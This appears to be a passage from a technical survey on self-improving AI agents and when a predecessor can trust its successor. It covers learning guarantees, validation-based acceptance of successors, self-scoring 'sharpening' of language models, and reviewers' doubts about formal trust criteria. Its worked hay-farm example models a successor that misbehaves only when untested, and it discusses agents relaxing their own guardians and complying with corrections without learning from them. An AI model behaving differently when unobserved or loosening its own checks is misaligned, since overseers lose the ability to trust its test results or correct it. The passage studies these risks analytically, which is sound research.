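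Wang and colleagues consider every rule that the agent could reach through its own modifications. They prove that the agent keeps a learning guarantee if and only if the combined family of these rules has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, with enough independent examples from a fixed source, the agent will probably find a rule almost as good as the best in the family, and that the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the source. An agent that can raise the degree of its polynomials without limit loses the guarantee, even if it raises the degree only when this improves its fit.

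The theorem applies the standard result about VC dimension to a new object, the family an agent can reach. Without the guarantee, no fixed number of examples is enough for every possible source of data. The agent may still learn, because the source it actually faces may be much easier than the worst one.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a successor when it meets two conditions. It must beat its predecessor on separate validation cases by a set margin, and it must stay within a family of limited capacity that the designers chose before seeing those cases. The margin is large enough to cover every member of the family at once, so the agent can reuse the validation cases any number of times. If each accepted change must reduce the true error by at least 0.01, and the error starts at 0.30 and can't fall below 0.10, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

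For a large family, this protection makes the test too strict to be useful. The uncertainty in the validation scores is roughly √(K/n), where K is the family's capacity and n is the number of validation cases. With a capacity of 10,000 and 1,000 cases, the uncertainty is more than 3. Error rates can't exceed 1, so no successor could pass.

The agent must also be unable to relax the rule. Wang and colleagues point out that if the agent may improve its guardian, something must guard the guardian, and they don't claim to have solved this regress. In the DGM, people set the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and it stayed fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems, including one called Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

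*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the capacity result to people's attempts to correct an AI system. If the system can increase its capacity without limit, it might comply with all the corrections it receives and still learn nothing general from them. As with the original theorem, the usual guarantees no longer rule out this possibility.

### When the predecessor marks the answers

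When there is no answer key, a language model can score its own answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a process called sharpening. The base model, P, assigns a score to each possible answer, and training produces a successor, Q, that gives high-scoring answers more often. The simplest score is the logarithm of the probability that P assigns to the whole answer.

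Training Q on answers that P wrote and selected can't give Q any information that P lacked. It may still help, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A model builds an answer one piece at a time, and the most likely first piece may not begin the most likely complete answer, so P can assign a high probability to an answer that it would rarely produce. P can search for such answers by writing 50 and keeping the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Training on the selected answers then lets Q produce similar ones without repeating the search, provided P produces good answers often enough for some to appear among the 50.

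Huang and colleagues tested the selection step with seven models on six sets of problems, comparing it with the ordinary method of always choosing the most likely next piece of text. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 42 combinations and fell in the other 18. Mistral-7B improved by 26.1% on a set of mathematics problems, relative to its original accuracy. GPT-3.5 got 11.8% worse on a set of school arithmetic problems.

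The losses are unsurprising, since P's own probabilities determine what counts as better. Suppose P gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.35, a particular wrong answer 0.40, and other answers the rest. If P picks answers at random according to these probabilities, it is right 35% of the time. A fully sharpened successor always gives that wrong answer, but it would always be right if the two probabilities were swapped. Sharpening therefore helps when P's most confident answers tend to be correct, which P can't tell from its own confidence. A farm agent that wrongly takes ten dry days as a sign that the next will be dry would approve of a successor that made the same mistake more consistently.

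### Whether formal criteria are needed

Some researchers doubt that AI developers will ever need a formal account of trust. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, collected reviews from its own reviewers and outside experts. The papers they reviewed covered a theorem prover that can reason about its own proofs and two approaches to logical uncertainty that preceded logical induction.

The strongest doubts came from Open Philanthropy's reviewers. One thought the problems of self-reference in formal logic would probably not arise for probabilistic reasoners that judged their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. This reviewer expected developers to train systems to reason well, and thought the systems' reliability would be "ultimately an empirical question". Another expected AI systems to use logic where it helped, without basing all their reasoning on proofs. A third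 cared more about whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now than about what it would do given unlimited time. This reviewer gave the example of Q-learning, a popular training method that consistently overestimates how good a situation is. Researchers had noticed this bias and developed a version that corrected it.

The outside reviewers mostly criticised the papers' assumptions and the enormous computing time their algorithms required. One asked how someone who had to act soon could know whether an early probability was close to its final value. That objection also applies to logical induction, whose guarantees hold only in the limit. The outside reviewer of the theorem prover considered it an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet used it on a program that updates itself.

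These reviews are from 2016, before the theorems about Value and tiling. The first reviewer's main point is little disputed now, since Demski and colleagues share it. People still disagree about whether test results are enough without a theory of trust.

Demski replies, on his page for MATS, that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it. He wants researchers to state their assumptions and connect them to their conclusions, though he doesn't ask for a proof of absolute safety, which he considers impossible. He adds that it is especially hard to generalise from observations of intelligent agents, because they can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often deliberately. Relying on test results therefore requires a reason to expect that Q will go on behaving as it did in the tests.

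In the hay farm example, suppose P gives a probability of 0.6 to Q being sound, 0.2 to Q always reading the barometer backwards, and 0.2 to Q reading it backwards only when nobody is testing it. Handing over is then worth 53 − 46 × 0.4 = 34.6, less than the 40 that P expects without Q. If Q passes a long series of tests, P can rule out the successor that always reads the barometer backwards. The probability that Q will read it backwards in use then falls from 0.4 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and handing over is worth 53 − 46 × 0.25 = 41.5. Passing the tests therefore changes P's decision, as the sceptics would expect.

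If the initial probabilities were instead 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, then after the same results the probability of a reversed reading in use would be 0.375, and handing over would be worth only 35.75. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the sound successor and the one that behaves well only during tests would both pass them. P would need other evidence, such as an inspection of Q's code or knowledge of how its developers trained it. P can use a criterion such as Value to decide what to do once it has these probabilities, but not to decide whether the last of them should be 0.2 or 0.3.
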